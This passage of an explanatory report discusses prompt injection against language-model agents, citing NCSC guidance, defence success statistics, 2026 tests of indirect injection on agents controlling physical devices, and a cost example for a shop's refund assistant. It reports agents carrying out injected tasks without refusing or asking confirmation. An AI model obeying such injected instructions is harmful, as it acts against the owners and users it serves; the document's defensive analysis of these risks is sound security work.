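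*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this doesn't work for language models. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The agency thinks prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's warning that confusing the two attacks puts systems at risk. A developer who understands SQL injection may wait for a fix that doesn't exist. The Record quotes the agency's description of prompt injection as a "residual risk" to manage through careful design, building and operation.

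Known defences can still remove much of the exposure. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2% of attacks succeeded against unprotected systems. A content filter reduced this to 41.0%, clearer separation of instructions from other text brought it to 23.4%, and the complete set of defences brought it to 8.7%. A developer who knew about these defences and applied them all would have stopped roughly seven of every eight attacks that otherwise succeeded in that test. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated, so a more skilled attacker would succeed more often than the 8.7% average.

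A low success rate also offers less protection when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an 8.7% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 60% chance of at least one success. Bengio and colleagues report a similar result, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. Sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts, though that rate had been falling slightly.

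Tests from 2026 give no reason to think that newer models have solved the problem. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, 65.1% of all 3,000 injections succeeded. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that control physical devices, and indirect prompt injection worked in 82 to 91% of cases in each of five settings, including three with GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the number of cases was probably small and the true rates could be quite different. Both tests also used different attacks and tasks from the earlier ones, so the higher figures don't mean that models have become worse. No model in the robotics tests refused a task or asked for confirmation before acting, so an owner who wants a confirmation step needs the surrounding software to enforce it.

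Controls of this kind also gave the best results in the reconstructions by Wang and colleagues, but they make the agent less useful. According to The Record, the person who proposed one solution admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Suppose attackers try 100 times a year to get a €1,000 refund from the shop's refund assistant, and succeed as often as in the 2025 test. Without protection, the shop would lose about €73,000. The full set of defences against injection would reduce the loss to €8,700, and the €50 limit alone would reduce it to about €3,700. With both, the shop would lose about €435. To eliminate the remaining loss, it would have to stop the assistant from paying refunds on its own.
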